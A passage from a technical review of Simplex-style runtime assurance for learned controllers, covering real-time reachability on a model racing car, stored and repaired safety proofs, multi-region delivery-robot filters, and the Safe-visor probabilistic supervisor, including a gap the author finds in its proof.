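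Even with blending, 41% of the robots in the largest team did not arrive, and no theorem guarantees that they eventually would. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) explains why a collision check cannot provide such a guarantee. The check uses a single state to determine whether two robots are too close, but deadlock and livelock depend on how the robots respond to each other over time. A filter that checks only safety may even block the movement that would clear the jam.

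Recent designs still have the same gaps. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) presents a filter that protects teams of different kinds of robots, but the filter guarantees safety only at the moments when the controller updates its commands, and it does not guarantee progress.

Designers can guarantee progress if they have more control over the design. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a table of numbers to set how strongly each robot yields to the others. It proves that deadlock cannot occur if this table and the controller that proposes the robots' movements meet certain conditions. A designer could not check those conditions for a black-box controller.

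## Computing and enlarging the proven region at run time

Black-Box Simplex stores a checked plan instead of using a recoverable region. Other designs keep the region and the verified baseline controller but do part of the proof while the plant is running, to avoid needless takeovers when the region proved in advance is too small.

### Why regions proved in advance are too small

Suppose the designers of the braking vehicle could prove the brakes safe only in states with at least 3 m of spare distance. From 10 m away at 4 m/s, coasting for one second would leave 2 m to spare. The decision module would reject that command and brake needlessly.

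Proofs fall short in this way because software cannot, in general, compute exactly which states a plant can reach. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, note that no program can do this for every plant that combines continuous motion with abrupt changes of mode. Tools instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain the reachable states. If that set includes an unsafe state, the proof fails, even if the plant could never reach that state.

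The excess also builds up over time. Many tools enclose the reachable states in an axis-aligned box. If the plant's motion rotates a square set by 45 degrees, the box around the result is √2 times as wide. After eight such steps, each starting from the previous box, the real set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. More complex shapes fit more closely, but Maderbacher and colleagues point out that they make it harder to check whether a proof is complete.

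Another cause, which Jäger and colleagues describe, is that a single region for all operating conditions has to allow for the worst of them. For example, a delivery robot on a gentle bend has to stay within a region that is also safe for the sharpest bends on its route.

### Looking ahead from the current state

One remedy is to let the plant leave the small region as long as the backup can bring it back. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) compute the reachable set under the backup's control during operation. If the whole set is inside the proven region at some point within the prediction horizon, and avoids unsafe states on the way, the current state is safe even if it lies outside the region. The calculation covers only one starting point and a short time, so overestimation of the reachable set has less chance to build up.

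In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2015), Bak, Johnson and colleagues proved that a decision module can combine proofs completed in advance with reachable sets computed during operation and still guarantee safety. On an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier approach. The journal version, published under the same title in 2016, gives the gain as "over twice as large" and adds tests on small embedded processors, which it describes as the first real-time computation of this kind on such hardware.

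### A racing car that looks one second ahead

In 2022, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues used the same algorithm to protect a one-tenth-scale model racing car (*On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*). *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) also examines real-time reachability as a way to keep autonomous vehicles safe.

The car's state consists of its position, speed v and heading θ. With steering angle δ and throttle input u, the heading and speed follow

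θ̇ = v tan(δ) / 0.45

v̇ = −c₁v + c₁c₂(u − c₃),

where 0.45 m is the sum of the distances from the center of mass to the front and the rear. Musau and colleagues found the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ by fitting the equations to recorded data, once for the simulator and once for the real car.

In every control period of 50 milliseconds, the software checks the learned controller's command:

1. It assumes that the car holds this command for one second.
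2. It divides the second into ten steps and computes boxes that contain every state the car could be in.
3. It compares each box with the track walls and with any obstacles, whose positions it knows in advance.
4. If time remains, it halves the step and starts again, with 20 boxes, then 40, and so on.

Smaller steps give tighter boxes, so if a box touches a wall, the software stops the round and restarts with half the step, until the step becomes too small for accurate arithmetic. The boxes in every round enclose all the reachable states, so one round without contact proves that the second is safe, and further rounds can only remove false alarms.

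The check has a time limit of 25 milliseconds. Before each new round, the software estimates that the round will take twice as long as the last one, and stops if that would exceed the limit.

Musau and colleagues compared four learned controllers that only steer, while a separate controller holds the speed. Two were trained to imitate a program that keeps the car in the middle of an empty track. The first is a large network that uses camera images, and the second is a small network that uses nine distance readings from a laser scanner. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning. One is a network of the same small design, and the other is a linear rule that multiplies 271 distance readings by fixed weights. None of the four was trained with obstacles.

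If the check finds a possible collision, a safety controller that steers toward gaps takes over. The learned controller regains control after its commands have passed the check for 25 periods (1.25 seconds).

### What one second of lookahead proves

A successful check proves that the car will hit nothing in the next second if its command stays the same. But the Simplex proof requires that the safety controller could still keep the car safe if it took over after one control period.

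With a one-second lookahead, the decision module of the vehicle approaching the wall would allow coasting at 10 m and again at 6 m. At 2 m it would switch to the brakes, which need 4 m to stop the vehicle. With a two-second lookahead, the module would reject coasting at 6 m, and the vehicle would stop 2 m from the wall.

Musau and colleagues based their one-second horizon on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. But their safety controller looks for a gap to drive through, and the stopping time doesn't show whether one exists. They chose not to verify this controller and acknowledge that the car can get into states from which every path ends in a collision. So although the reachable sets are rigorous, the complete system has no safety guarantee.

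### Collisions, false alarms and running times

In the simulator, the car crashed in 93 of 1,440 runs of up to a minute each. Of these crashes, 53 involved the two imitation learners at 1.5 m/s, the highest speed. If Musau and colleagues spread the runs evenly over their settings, these learners crashed in 22% of their 240 runs at that speed, compared with 3% for all other runs. A longer horizon eliminated the crashes in later runs, as the wall example would suggest. Musau and colleagues attribute the need for a longer horizon to the simulator's friction model.

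The real car had no collisions in 80 runs on a track without obstacles, but the learned controllers drove for only a small part of that time. This table gives their share of the driving in the simulator, with six randomly placed traffic cones, and on the real car, with the 25-millisecond budget.

| Learned controller | Simulator, 0.5 m/s | Simulator, 1.0 m/s | Simulator, 1.5 m/s | Real car, 0.5 m/s | Real car, 1.0 m/s |
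|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| Laser network, imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% | 24% | 14% |
| Laser network, reinforcement learning | 43% | 13% | 9% | 26% | 10% |
| Linear rule, reinforcement learning | 67% | 46% | 27% | 21% | 24% |

The clean record on the real track is thus mainly evidence that the gap-following controller works there.

Many of the takeovers were probably false alarms. The check assumes that the car holds its steering angle for a second, whereas the network would have corrected it 20 times in that period. At 1 m/s, a car with fixed steering travels a meter in a second, which is often enough to reach a wall on a narrow, winding track. Most of the real track was less than 1 m wide, while the simulated one was at least 2 m wide everywhere.

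A check that predicted the later commands would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also have to predict the sensor readings those commands depend on. For the camera network, that would mean generating the images the car's camera would capture from each future position, and Musau and colleagues do not know how to do this in a useful way.

On the car's own computer, the algorithm's checks took 9 to 11 milliseconds on average with a 25-millisecond budget, and at most 0.07% of them overran. With a 10-millisecond budget, up to 1.7% overran.

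For the camera network at 1.0 m/s, the longest check in each run averaged 31.6 milliseconds over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8. Given that spread, at least one check almost certainly took more than 50 milliseconds, which is longer than the control period. The car ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that a program gets the processor in time.

Lübke and Schupp (2021) address part of this problem in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*. They show that a single factor sets both the precision of the reachable set and the number of steps in the calculation. The software can therefore choose a precision whose worst-case running time fits the time left, instead of refining the set until time runs out. The smallest bound they report on worst-case running time is 32.861 milliseconds on a microcontroller.

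### Proofs that the system keeps

The racing car discards its reachable sets after every period and computes new ones, even when it passes the same corner on the next lap. Maderbacher and colleagues store what they prove, so the proven region grows to cover the places where the advanced controller tries to take the system.

Two hybrid automata describe the plant and the baseline controller. A hybrid automaton is a set of modes, each with its own equations of motion, together with rules for switching between them. A third automaton monitors the safety requirement. It enters a "bad" mode when the plant breaks the requirement and stays there permanently. A violation during a control period therefore still shows up at the end of the period, which avoids the gap in the barrier-certificate and robot-team designs.

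The software does the first proof before the plant runs. Starting from a small set of initial states, it computes where the baseline controller can take the plant. If the newly computed states all lie inside sets it has already found, the computation has reached a fixpoint, and the baseline controller can never take the plant outside those sets. If the sets also contain no bad state, they form the first recoverable region.

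During operation, the decision module applies the usual forward test with a reachable set. If some of the predicted states lie outside the region, the software treats them as suspicious and tries to prove them safe:

1. It enlarges the suspicious set a little in every dimension, so that the proof will also cover nearby states.
2. It computes, period by period, where the baseline controller would take the plant from there.
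3. If the plant could reach a bad state, the attempt fails.
4. If the states from some period all lie in the known region or in sets from earlier periods, the attempt succeeds and the new sets join the region.
5. If neither happens within a fixed number of periods, the software treats the suspicious states as unsafe.

The printed pseudocode adds all the new sets except the suspicious one. This must be a mistake, because the same command would then trigger the same proof the next time. Repeating the proof would waste time but would not affect safety.

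If the baseline controller is not safe when it starts from the suspicious states, a repair step searches for a patch, which is a short list of commands that brings the plant from those states back into the region. The software can try every list up to a certain length, use templates, or copy the commands the advanced controller issues in simulation. Each candidate goes through the same reachability analysis as before, so the patch can come from an untrusted source. If a patch passes, the software adds it permanently to the baseline controller.

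Maderbacher and colleagues prove that neither step can make the region unsafe. Each added state has a command that leads to another state in the enlarged region, and the old states stay in it. The original Simplex induction therefore still applies after each change.

### An example with one variable

Their example is a plant with a single variable x, which must stay between −3 and 8. In the "up" mode x rises by 2 per control period, and in the "down" mode it falls by 1. The baseline controller selects "down" when x is between 0 and 5, and "up" when x is between −5 and 0. Everywhere else it leaves the mode unchanged.

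If x starts between 0 and 1, this controller keeps it between −1 and 2. From 1, for example, x falls to 0, rises to 2, and returns to 1. The first recoverable region therefore runs from −1 to 2. The advanced controller's objective is to maximize x, so it repeatedly pushes x toward the upper end of that region.

| Known region | Value the advanced controller tries to reach | What the baseline controller would do there | Result |
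|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 4 | Bring x down to 3, then 2 | A new proof extends the region to 4 |
| −1 to 4 | 6 | Let x rise to 8, then 10 | The patch "down, down" extends the region to 6 |
| −1 to 6 | 8 | Let x rise to 10 | A second repair extends the region to 8 |
| −1 to 8 | 10 | – | The baseline controller takes over |

The baseline controller causes the failure at x = 6, because its rule leaves the plant in the "up" mode. The patch takes x to 5 and then to 4, which is inside the known region.

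The lower end of the region stays at −1, although the requirement allows −3. The advanced controller never steers the system below −1, so the software does not compute a proof for those values.

### Requirements with a deadline

Most Simplex designs enforce limits on where the plant may be. Maderbacher and colleagues also enforce bounded liveness, a requirement that something must happen within a fixed time. They write it as

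G(ψ → F[0,t] φ),

which means that whenever condition ψ is true, condition φ must become true within t time units. G stands for "always" and F for "at some point".

One of their plants is a pair of connected water tanks. Neither level may exceed 0.8 m, and if the right tank falls to 0.12 m, it must be back up to 0.3 m within 30 time units. The second rule depends on how much time has passed since the level fell, so a region defined only by water levels could not enforce it. The monitoring automaton therefore starts a clock when the level falls to 0.12 m and enters its bad mode if the time limit expires before the level recovers. The clock reading becomes part of the plant's state, so the same low level can be recoverable early in the countdown but not near the end.

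This method needs a deadline, because if a rule required only that the tank be refilled eventually, the monitor could never report a violation.

In one test, the advanced controller never added water. Each time the tank ran low, the baseline controller took over at the last moment at which it could still meet the deadline. In another test, the advanced controller kept the inflow constantly high, and control switched rapidly between the two controllers once the tanks were nearly full. The design has no separate rule for returning control to the advanced controller that would prevent this, but it does test the first command after a return.

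### Race tracks with and without repair

The larger test used simulated versions of two Formula 1 tracks, Spielberg and Silverstone. The car had to stay on the road. It could enter the curbs, which cover the outer 10% of the road on each side, but had to leave them within two time units. The baseline controller drives to the center line, turns parallel to the road and stops. The advanced controller steers from one waypoint to the next. The method treats it as a black box, although it is not a neural network.

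The first region covered the middle of the road around the whole track. Over ten laps, most of the new proofs came in the first lap, and the number then settled at about 40 per lap. The car kept needing new proofs because it never repeated a lap exactly. Waypoints from a racing-line program, which cut close to the edge of the road, needed more proofs than waypoints in the middle.

If the software enlarges a suspicious set further, a successful proof covers more of the road, but the set is also more likely to include a state that makes the proof fail. In runs of 15,000 control periods that started without a known region, enlarging each set by 0.25 units led to 2,945 successful proofs and 123 interventions by the baseline controller, while enlarging by 1 unit led to 803 successful proofs and 268 interventions.

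For the repair test, Maderbacher and colleagues replaced the baseline controller with a minimal one. Its only command was "stop", and it applied only when the car was near the center line and pointing along the road. The software had to find how to handle all other situations by trying patches that turn the car to one heading, hold it for a while, and then turn to another. The listed settings allow 576 combinations.

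The number of repairs also fell after the first few laps, but more slowly than the number of proofs did with the complete baseline controller. The advanced controller performed about as well in the end. Computing ten laps took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing repairs in a simulator before the system goes into service.

The simulated car is much easier to protect than a real one because it can change speed instantly. It could safely stop anywhere on the road outside the curbs, so the one-command patch "stop" would have been enough in most places, but the template included only turns. The model also has only 36 headings, 10 degrees apart. A real car pointing 5 degrees away from the nearest modeled heading would drift about 9 cm sideways for every meter it travels. The tests show that the region can grow to fit a controller, but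 the proofs do not cover a car with momentum.

### Several backups and a region for the bend ahead

Because the proofs require heavy computation, Jäger and colleagues prove many regions safe in advance and combine the relevant ones at run time. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its path, and its safe region depends on how sharply the path bends.

The proof first finds a small ellipse of position and heading errors that shrink under the baseline controller on every bend. It then divides the possible errors into cells and the possible bends into narrow ranges. For each cell and range, the software computes the reachable set over 3.5 seconds. It accepts the cell if the robot stays within 1 m of the path and enters the ellipse. Otherwise, it splits the cell and checks each part.

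During operation, the decision module estimates which bends the robot will meet before it could complete a recovery. The current region consists of the cells that are safe for all of those bends, so it is at least as large as a region of cells that are safe for every possible bend.

The robot also has two baseline controllers that use the same steering rule with different settings. One drives at up to 1 m/s and has a larger region, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The learned controller's command passes if either baseline could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the faster baseline can take over from the slower one once the state is in the faster one's region. The learned controller regains control when the state is inside the ellipse. According to the pseudocode, its first command after that is sent without a check, although the group's 2025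 design did check it.

The method assumes that the path ahead is known. On the real robot, the software estimates the bend from a wide window of waypoints to filter out noise. This can cause an error in the unsafe direction by making a sharp bend look gentler than it is.

Combining regions in this way also leaves a gap in the proof, because each reachable set covers a recovery within only one range of bends. Suppose the robot starts from a state that is safe on both left and right bends. On a left bend, it may swing to a position that would not be safe on a right bend. If the path turns right at that moment, neither proof covers the recovery. The designers could close the gap by letting the bend vary during each reachability calculation, though the regions would probably shrink.

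Jäger and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs on winding paths, reversing the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. The gap did not cause a failure in any of them, and the largest deviation was 0.982 m. Having both baseline controllers available gave a fairly small gain. The advanced controller kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 m off the path, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with only one or the other.

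Those runs used the same equations as the proofs. On the real robot, predicting one control period ahead allowed deviations of up to 11 m. Predicting ten periods ahead kept the robot within 1 m when it had only one baseline controller. With both controllers, 3 of 43 interventions exceeded the 1 m limit, by up to 11 cm. Only predicting 15 periods ahead was safe in every test.

The longer prediction is a safety margin found by trial and error, so the proof does not cover it. Using a 12-period prediction, Jäger and colleagues then tested a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the baseline controllers took over three times, for about a second each.

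### Repeated and remembered proofs

The three designs compute at different times, prove different things, and ran on different computers, so their running times are only roughly comparable.

| Design | Computing in advance | Computing in each control period | A positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musau and colleagues | Fitting the model | About 10 ms | No collision for one second if the command stays the same |
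| Maderbacher and colleagues | About 20 minutes | About 10 ms, plus up to 1 s for a new proof | The baseline controller can meet the requirements forever |
| Jäger and colleagues | About 100 minutes per baseline controller | 0.03 ms on average, 4.1 ms at most | A baseline controller can recover if the bend stays in one range |

Storing proofs saves computing time here by reducing the number of new proofs needed. A lap of the simulated track takes about 2,000 control periods. A proof in every period could take up to half an hour of computing per lap, whereas 40 new proofs take less than 40 seconds. The routine check is no faster, since testing a command against the stored region takes about as long as the racing car's whole calculation.

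A stored proof is valid only while the model it relies on remains accurate. If the road gets wet or a barrier is moved, the stored region may include states that are no longer safe. A check repeated every period can use the latest map and model, as Real-DRL does when it recomputes its backup from the robot's current state. Further training of the network does not invalidate the stored proofs, because they concern only the baseline controller.

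The designs also differ in how they handle unfinished calculations. Maderbacher and colleagues treat a state as unsafe until its proof is complete. In the meantime, the baseline controller drives inside the region already proved, and the full guarantee still holds. The new proof can finish in the background or after the trip, and the decision module uses it from then on. Only the short check of each command has to meet a deadline.

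In the published tests, however, the simulation waited for each proof. A real car with the model racer's 50-millisecond period would run under the baseline controller for up to 20 periods during a one-second proof. The advanced controller would therefore lose much more time on its first lap than it did in the tests.

The racing car has no earlier proof to rely on. Its software always completes a check before giving an answer, even if the answer is late, and nothing guarantees that the car is safe during the delay.

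## Safe-visor: a bound on the probability of failure

Reachable sets, stored proofs and permanently safe plans all depend on disturbances staying within a known limit. But engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which has no limit. Under that model, every period brings a tiny chance of a disturbance large enough to push the plant into an unsafe state, so no state is recoverable and no plan is permanently safe.

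Designers can cut off the noise distribution, for instance at five standard deviations. The guarantee then fails whenever the noise exceeds that limit, about once in 1.7 million periods. The recoverable region must also allow for near-worst noise in every period, although a long run of such noise is practically impossible.

The Safe-visor architecture is meant to keep the probability of breaking the safety requirement within H periods at or below a limit ρ, such as 1%. The designer chooses both H and ρ. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues describe the architecture in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). It extends a simpler version from *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2019 conference paper by Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo.

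### The safety advisor

The baseline controller in this design is the safety advisor. It only minimizes the probability of failure and does not attempt the plant's task.

Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that command a takes the plant from state s to state s′ in one period. Let Vₙ(s) be the lowest failure probability that any controller can achieve over the next n periods. V is 1 in every unsafe state, and V₀ is 0 in every safe one. For safe states, the software works backward from the end of the horizon:

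Vₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ Σ Vₙ(s′) T(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′.

The command that achieves the minimum goes into a table, so during operation the advisor only has to look it up.

One of the 2019 test plants is a heated room that must stay between 19 and 21°C for six hours. The control period is nine minutes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2°C. The room starts at 19.01°C, and nearly full heating brings the expected temperature after one period to about 19.48°C. That is 2.4 standard deviations above the lower limit, so the risk in that period is about 0.8%. Once the room reaches 20°C, both limits are five standard deviations away and the risk is almost zero. The advisor alone failed in 0.82% of a million simulated runs, so nearly all of its risk came from the first nine minutes.

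### The supervisor's test

The supervisor is the decision module. It adds up the risks already taken and the risks still to come, and accepts the unverified controller's command only if the total stays within the limit. The 2019 version of the test, for a command a proposed after k periods, is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₖ) × (1 − Σ V(s′) T(s′ | s, a)) ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here rᵢ is the probability that the command in period i would lead to an unsafe state, given the state at the time. The last factor is the probability of staying safe if the plant carries out the proposed command and then follows the advisor to the end, so V covers the H − k − 1 periods after this one. Past risks count even though the plant stayed safe, because the limit applies to the whole run. If they were dropped after each safe period, the controller could keep taking risks indefinitely.

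Suppose the horizon is five periods and the limit is 10%. In every state, the advisor's command has a 1% risk and the network's has a 3% risk.

| Period | Probability of staying safe if accepted | Total risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 × 0.99⁴ | 6.8% | Accept |
| 2 | 0.97² × 0.99³ | 8.7% | Accept |
| 3 | 0.97³ × 0.99² | 10.5% | Reject |
| 4 | 0.97³ × 0.99² | 10.5% | Reject |
| 5 | 0.97³ × 0.99² | 10.5% | Reject |

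The supervisor accepts two of the network's commands, and the run ends with a total risk of 8.7%. In period 3, it would still have accepted a milder command with a 2% risk, for a total of 9.6%.

### How the rule can exceed its limit

In that example, every state is equally risky. When the risk differs between states, the rule can break its own limit.

Suppose the horizon is two periods and the limit on the probability of failure is 10%. The network's first command leads to failure with probability 5%, and otherwise to state A or state B with equal probability, 47.5% each. If the advisor controls the remaining period, the probability of failure is zero from A and 10% from B. The estimated total is 5% + 47.5% × 10% = 9.75%, which is below the limit, so the supervisor accepts the command.

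If the plant reaches A, the network proposes another command with a 5% risk. The estimate is now 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%, and the supervisor accepts again. If the plant reaches B, the advisor takes over with its 10% risk. The true probability of failure is 5% + 47.5% × 5% + 47.5% × 10% = 12.1%.

The command passed the first test on the assumption that nothing would go wrong in A. The second test, made in A, no longer counts the risk the plant would have faced in B. In B, the same formula gives 14.5%. The published proof assumes that every possible history passes the test, but the advisor's commands don't have to pass it. The 2021 proofs rely on the same step, so the theorem does not hold for the rule as printed.

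A different way of counting closes the gap. The supervisor can charge each accepted command for the risk it adds compared with the advisor's command in the same state:

charge = Σ Vₙ(s′) T(s′ | s, a) − Vₙ₊₁(s).

It then accepts commands as long as the advisor's starting risk plus all the charges so far is at most ρ. The advisor's own commands have a charge of zero. In each period, the expected value of V rises by that period's charge, and at the end V is 1 if the plant has failed and 0 otherwise. The probability of failure therefore equals the starting risk plus the expected sum of the charges, and this total cannot exceed ρ.

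If the advisor could have kept the plant in the two-period example completely safe, the first command uses 9.75 points and leaves only 0.25, so the supervisor rejects the second command in A. In the five-period example, both rules lead to the same decisions.

### The theorem and the learned controller

The theorem of Zhong and colleagues is that, for any unverified controller,

P(the plant breaks the requirement within H periods) ≤ ρ.

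The advisor alone must be able to meet the limit from the starting state. With the corrected rule, the theorem holds for the model the supervisor uses.

Like the original Simplex proof, the bound holds however the controller was trained, because the risk assigned to a proposed command depends only on that command and the current state. The reward can therefore be designed for the task alone. Some other methods write the safety requirement into the reward, so their guarantees cover only controllers trained with that reward.

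### A finite model in place of the plant

The advisor's table needs a finite number of states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. The designers therefore divide the state space into cells and represent each cell by a single point, which gives a finite model that moves between these points with known probabilities. The 2019 version ignores the error from this approximation, so its bound applies to the finite model and not to the plant.

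The 2021 version runs the finite model alongside the plant and describes the error between them with two numbers, ε and δ. If the two systems match in one period, their outputs (the quantities used in the requirement) differ by at most ε in the next period, with probability at least 1 − δ. To maintain the match, the software translates each of the advisor's commands into a command for the plant, usually by adding a correction for the difference between the two states.

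Both numbers make the risk calculation more pessimistic. It becomes

Vₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ [(1 − δ) Σ Vₙ(s′) T(s′ | s, a) + δ],

which counts every loss of the match as a failure. The calculation also assumes the worst output within ε of the model's output. If the plant must stay within 0.5 m of a target and ε is 0.07 m, the model has to stay within 0.43 m.

The δ terms add up quickly. With δ = 1%, the calculated probability of failure over ten periods is at least 9.6%, even if the noise could never make the model itself fail. One of the tests covers 21,000 periods with a limit of 0.1%, so δ would have to be below about 5 in 100 million. In that test δ is zero, because the mathematical construction gives both systems the same noise and they differ only by a bounded rounding error.

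The supervisor must also reject any command that no command in the finite model can match closely enough, so it can reject commands that are not dangerous.

Finite models grow very quickly with the number of state variables. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one car following another, described by the gap between the cars and their two speeds. With 100 intervals per variable, the model has a million states and its probability table would take up about 149,000 gigabytes. They replaced it with a model that has one variable and 101 states, which needs about 1.6 megabytes. The smaller model has a large error, with ε = 0.8 for the requirement that the gap come down to between 0 and 3.

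### Requirements that depend on the past

As in the design of Maderbacher and colleagues, an automaton tracks the requirement, and its mode becomes part of the state. The software computes V for every combination of plant state and automaton mode, so the requirement can depend on earlier events.

For example, an electric motor must keep its speed between 1.5π and 2.5π radians per second. Once the speed has come within 0.125π of 2π, it must stay between 1.75π and 2.25π. The automaton enters its accepting mode if the motor breaks either rule, and the supervisor limits the probability of that.

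Other requirements specify a goal that the system must reach. For example, the car must bring the gap into the target range within eight periods, hold it there for three more, and keep it between 0 and 10 throughout. For these requirements, the automaton's accepting mode means success, and the supervisor limits the probability of not reaching that mode in time.

### Adding an opponent

In *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022) added a second player whose actions can work against the controller. Their plant is a quadrotor drone that must stay above a moving ground vehicle. The noise is random, but the vehicle's driver may accelerate in whatever way makes the drone's task hardest, and may choose after seeing the drone's command. The recursion therefore takes the worst case over the vehicle's accelerations and the average over the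 noise. The bound is meant to cover every driving strategy, although the proof has the same gap as before.

*Towards Safe AI*, a 2023 conference paper, applies this approach to a quadrotor flown by a neural network. The project page *Safe-sec-visor Architecture for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an extension that enforces security and safety requirements together.

### Tests with learned and deliberately bad controllers

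Only the motor test and the flight of a real quadrotor used learned controllers, both of them networks trained with DDPG. The other tests used plainly unsuitable controllers, such as a thermostat that never turns the heater on.

| Plant and unverified controller | Time covered | Limit | Failures without Safe-visor | Failures with Safe-visor | Commands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, heater always off | 6 hours | 1% | 100% | 0.98% | 19% |
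| Traffic light, alternating red and green | 13.6 hours | 0.05% | 100% | 0.042% | 8.5% |
| Motor, neural network | 7 minutes | 0.1% | 100% | 0 in 100,000 runs | 85% |
| Simulated quadrotor, random commands | 1 minute | 1% per axis | 100% | 0 in 100,000 runs | 70% |

The first two plants used the 2019 version, which has no allowance for model error. They came close to their limits without exceeding them, so the gap in the proof caused no visible problem. The motor and the quadrotor had no failures, probably because ε makes the later version's estimates pessimistic. This pessimism also makes the supervisor reject some commands it could have allowed.

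The motor test is the best evidence that a learned controller can be useful under this scheme. The network had to hold a speed of 2.1π, drop to 1.78π for 50 seconds, and then return. The lower speed is only 0.09 above the limit of 1.75π, which is less than the model error of 0.11, so the supervisor would probably have rejected many commands during those 50 seconds even if the network had held the speed perfectly. That period is 12% of the run and may account for most of the 15% of commands that the supervisor rejected.

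In the quadrotor simulation, the safe-visor rejected many commands for reasons that had little to do with danger. Under the published settings, the finite model cannot match an acceleration above about 1.9 m/s², even when its state exactly matches the plant's. The random controller's commands ranged up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction, so the safe-visor would reject about a quarter of them for this reason alone. The ground vehicle also accelerated at random, so the simulation did not test the bound against a hostile driver.

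On the real quadrotor, the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the network's commands on one axis and 8% on the other. Zhong and colleagues explain that the network performed worse than in simulation because its training model did not match the real quadrotor. The quadrotor stayed within its limits with Safe-visor and exceeded them without it. But because the supervisor accepted so few of the network's commands, the flight mainly shows that the advisor can fly the quadrotor.

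The supervisor needs little computing time. It took 0.38 milliseconds on average for the motor, whose control period is 20 milliseconds, and about 4 milliseconds for the real quadrotor, whose period is 100 milliseconds. A finer grid makes the bound tighter but the check slower. For the motor, going from 100 cells to 3,600 cut ε from 0.50 to 0.08 and raised the average time from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds.

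### Machines that run for years

The 0.1% limit for the motor covers only seven minutes of operation. A controller with a 0.1% chance of failure in every seven-minute window would fail about once every five days. Keeping the risk below 1% per year would require a limit of about 1 in 7.5 million per window, which is too low to test with 100,000 simulated runs.

Running one window after another also requires care at the boundaries, because the supervisor does not account for anything after the horizon. Suppose the vehicle from the first section is 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with one period left in the window, and the network proposes full acceleration. The supervisor would assign no risk to the command because the vehicle would not crash within the horizon, even though it could no longer stop in time.

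The 2019 version avoids this by using a horizon over which the advisor can meet the limit from every safe state. That works for a room but not for a plant with a lot of inertia. For such plants, the designer could count a window's final state as a failure unless the advisor can meet the limit from that state over the next window. The risk over N windows would then be at most N times ρ.

The total probability of failure grows over time even with a perfect controller. In the room, the safest possible command, which targets 20°C, still has a risk of about 6 in 10 million per period. With 58,400 periods in a year, the risk is at least 3.3% per year and nearly 50% over 20 years. This hardly matters if failure means that a room gets slightly too cold, but for a plant whose failures injure people, the designer would have to reduce the noise or widen the safety margin.

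These figures also depend on how well the normal distribution describes very rare noise, which is hard to measure. If the noise in the room had a standard deviation of 0.22°C instead of 0.2°C, the lowest possible risk for a year would rise from 3.3% to about 27%. The supervisor would keep using the smaller figure, and a few hours of testing would be unlikely to reveal the error.

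## When learned perception and shared computers break the assumptions

A wrong noise model makes the Safe-visor bound too optimistic. A wrong measurement can also make any switching test too optimistic, because the decision module checks the state it receives, which may differ from the plant's actual state. The test also depends on the computer that runs it.

### Guarantees that start from a known state

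Phan and colleagues explicitly assume full knowledge of the state. Other proofs build the assumption into their definitions. The barrier-certificate test of Damare and colleagues includes an error term for its prediction but none for the measurement. The safety theorem of Mehmood and colleagues requires every accepted plan to be safe when executed from the plant's true state. In Real-DRL, Mao and colleagues treat the sensor reading as the state, and their buffer zone allows for delays but not for sensor error.

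Small errors are manageable if the designers know how large they can get. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall has a range sensor that can be wrong by at most 1 m. When the sensor reads 10 m, the decision module can test for 9 m instead, and coasting at 4 m/s still passes. Sheikhi and colleagues did something similar with reachable sets for their robot team.

Bounding the measurement error doesn't work for a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images. If the network misses a wall, the decision module gets no distance to it, and no useful bound covers that error.

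Neural networks also make timing harder to guarantee. They usually run on large software libraries under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, often on graphics processors built for high average speed, so their response times vary widely. On a shared computer, they could increase the risk of late takeovers like those that caused the SOTER drone's crashes.

### One chip, two separate computers

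Mehmood and colleagues suggested running unproven controllers on separate hardware. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, get a similar separation on a single chip by using a hypervisor. This software runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines, each with its own processor cores and memory.

One virtual machine, the rich domain, runs the neural network under Linux. The other, the safe domain, reads the safety-critical sensors, drives the motors, and runs the backup controller and the decision module. The network gets its measurements from the safe domain and writes its commands to a shared buffer. It has no direct access to the motors, so a crash or a break-in on the Linux side can delay or corrupt its commands but should not affect the safety software, as long as the hypervisor and the chip work correctly.

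The decision module monitors the plant's state and whether the network's commands arrive on time. In the general design, it can also read the network's outputs and internal activations. Nesti and colleagues also mention input checks such as out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, but they leave these to future work and use none in their two experiments. Input checks could give an early warning when a camera image causes the network to make an error while the plant's state still looks normal, but they are statistical and can miss a bad input.

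### A pendulum with a 4-millisecond deadline

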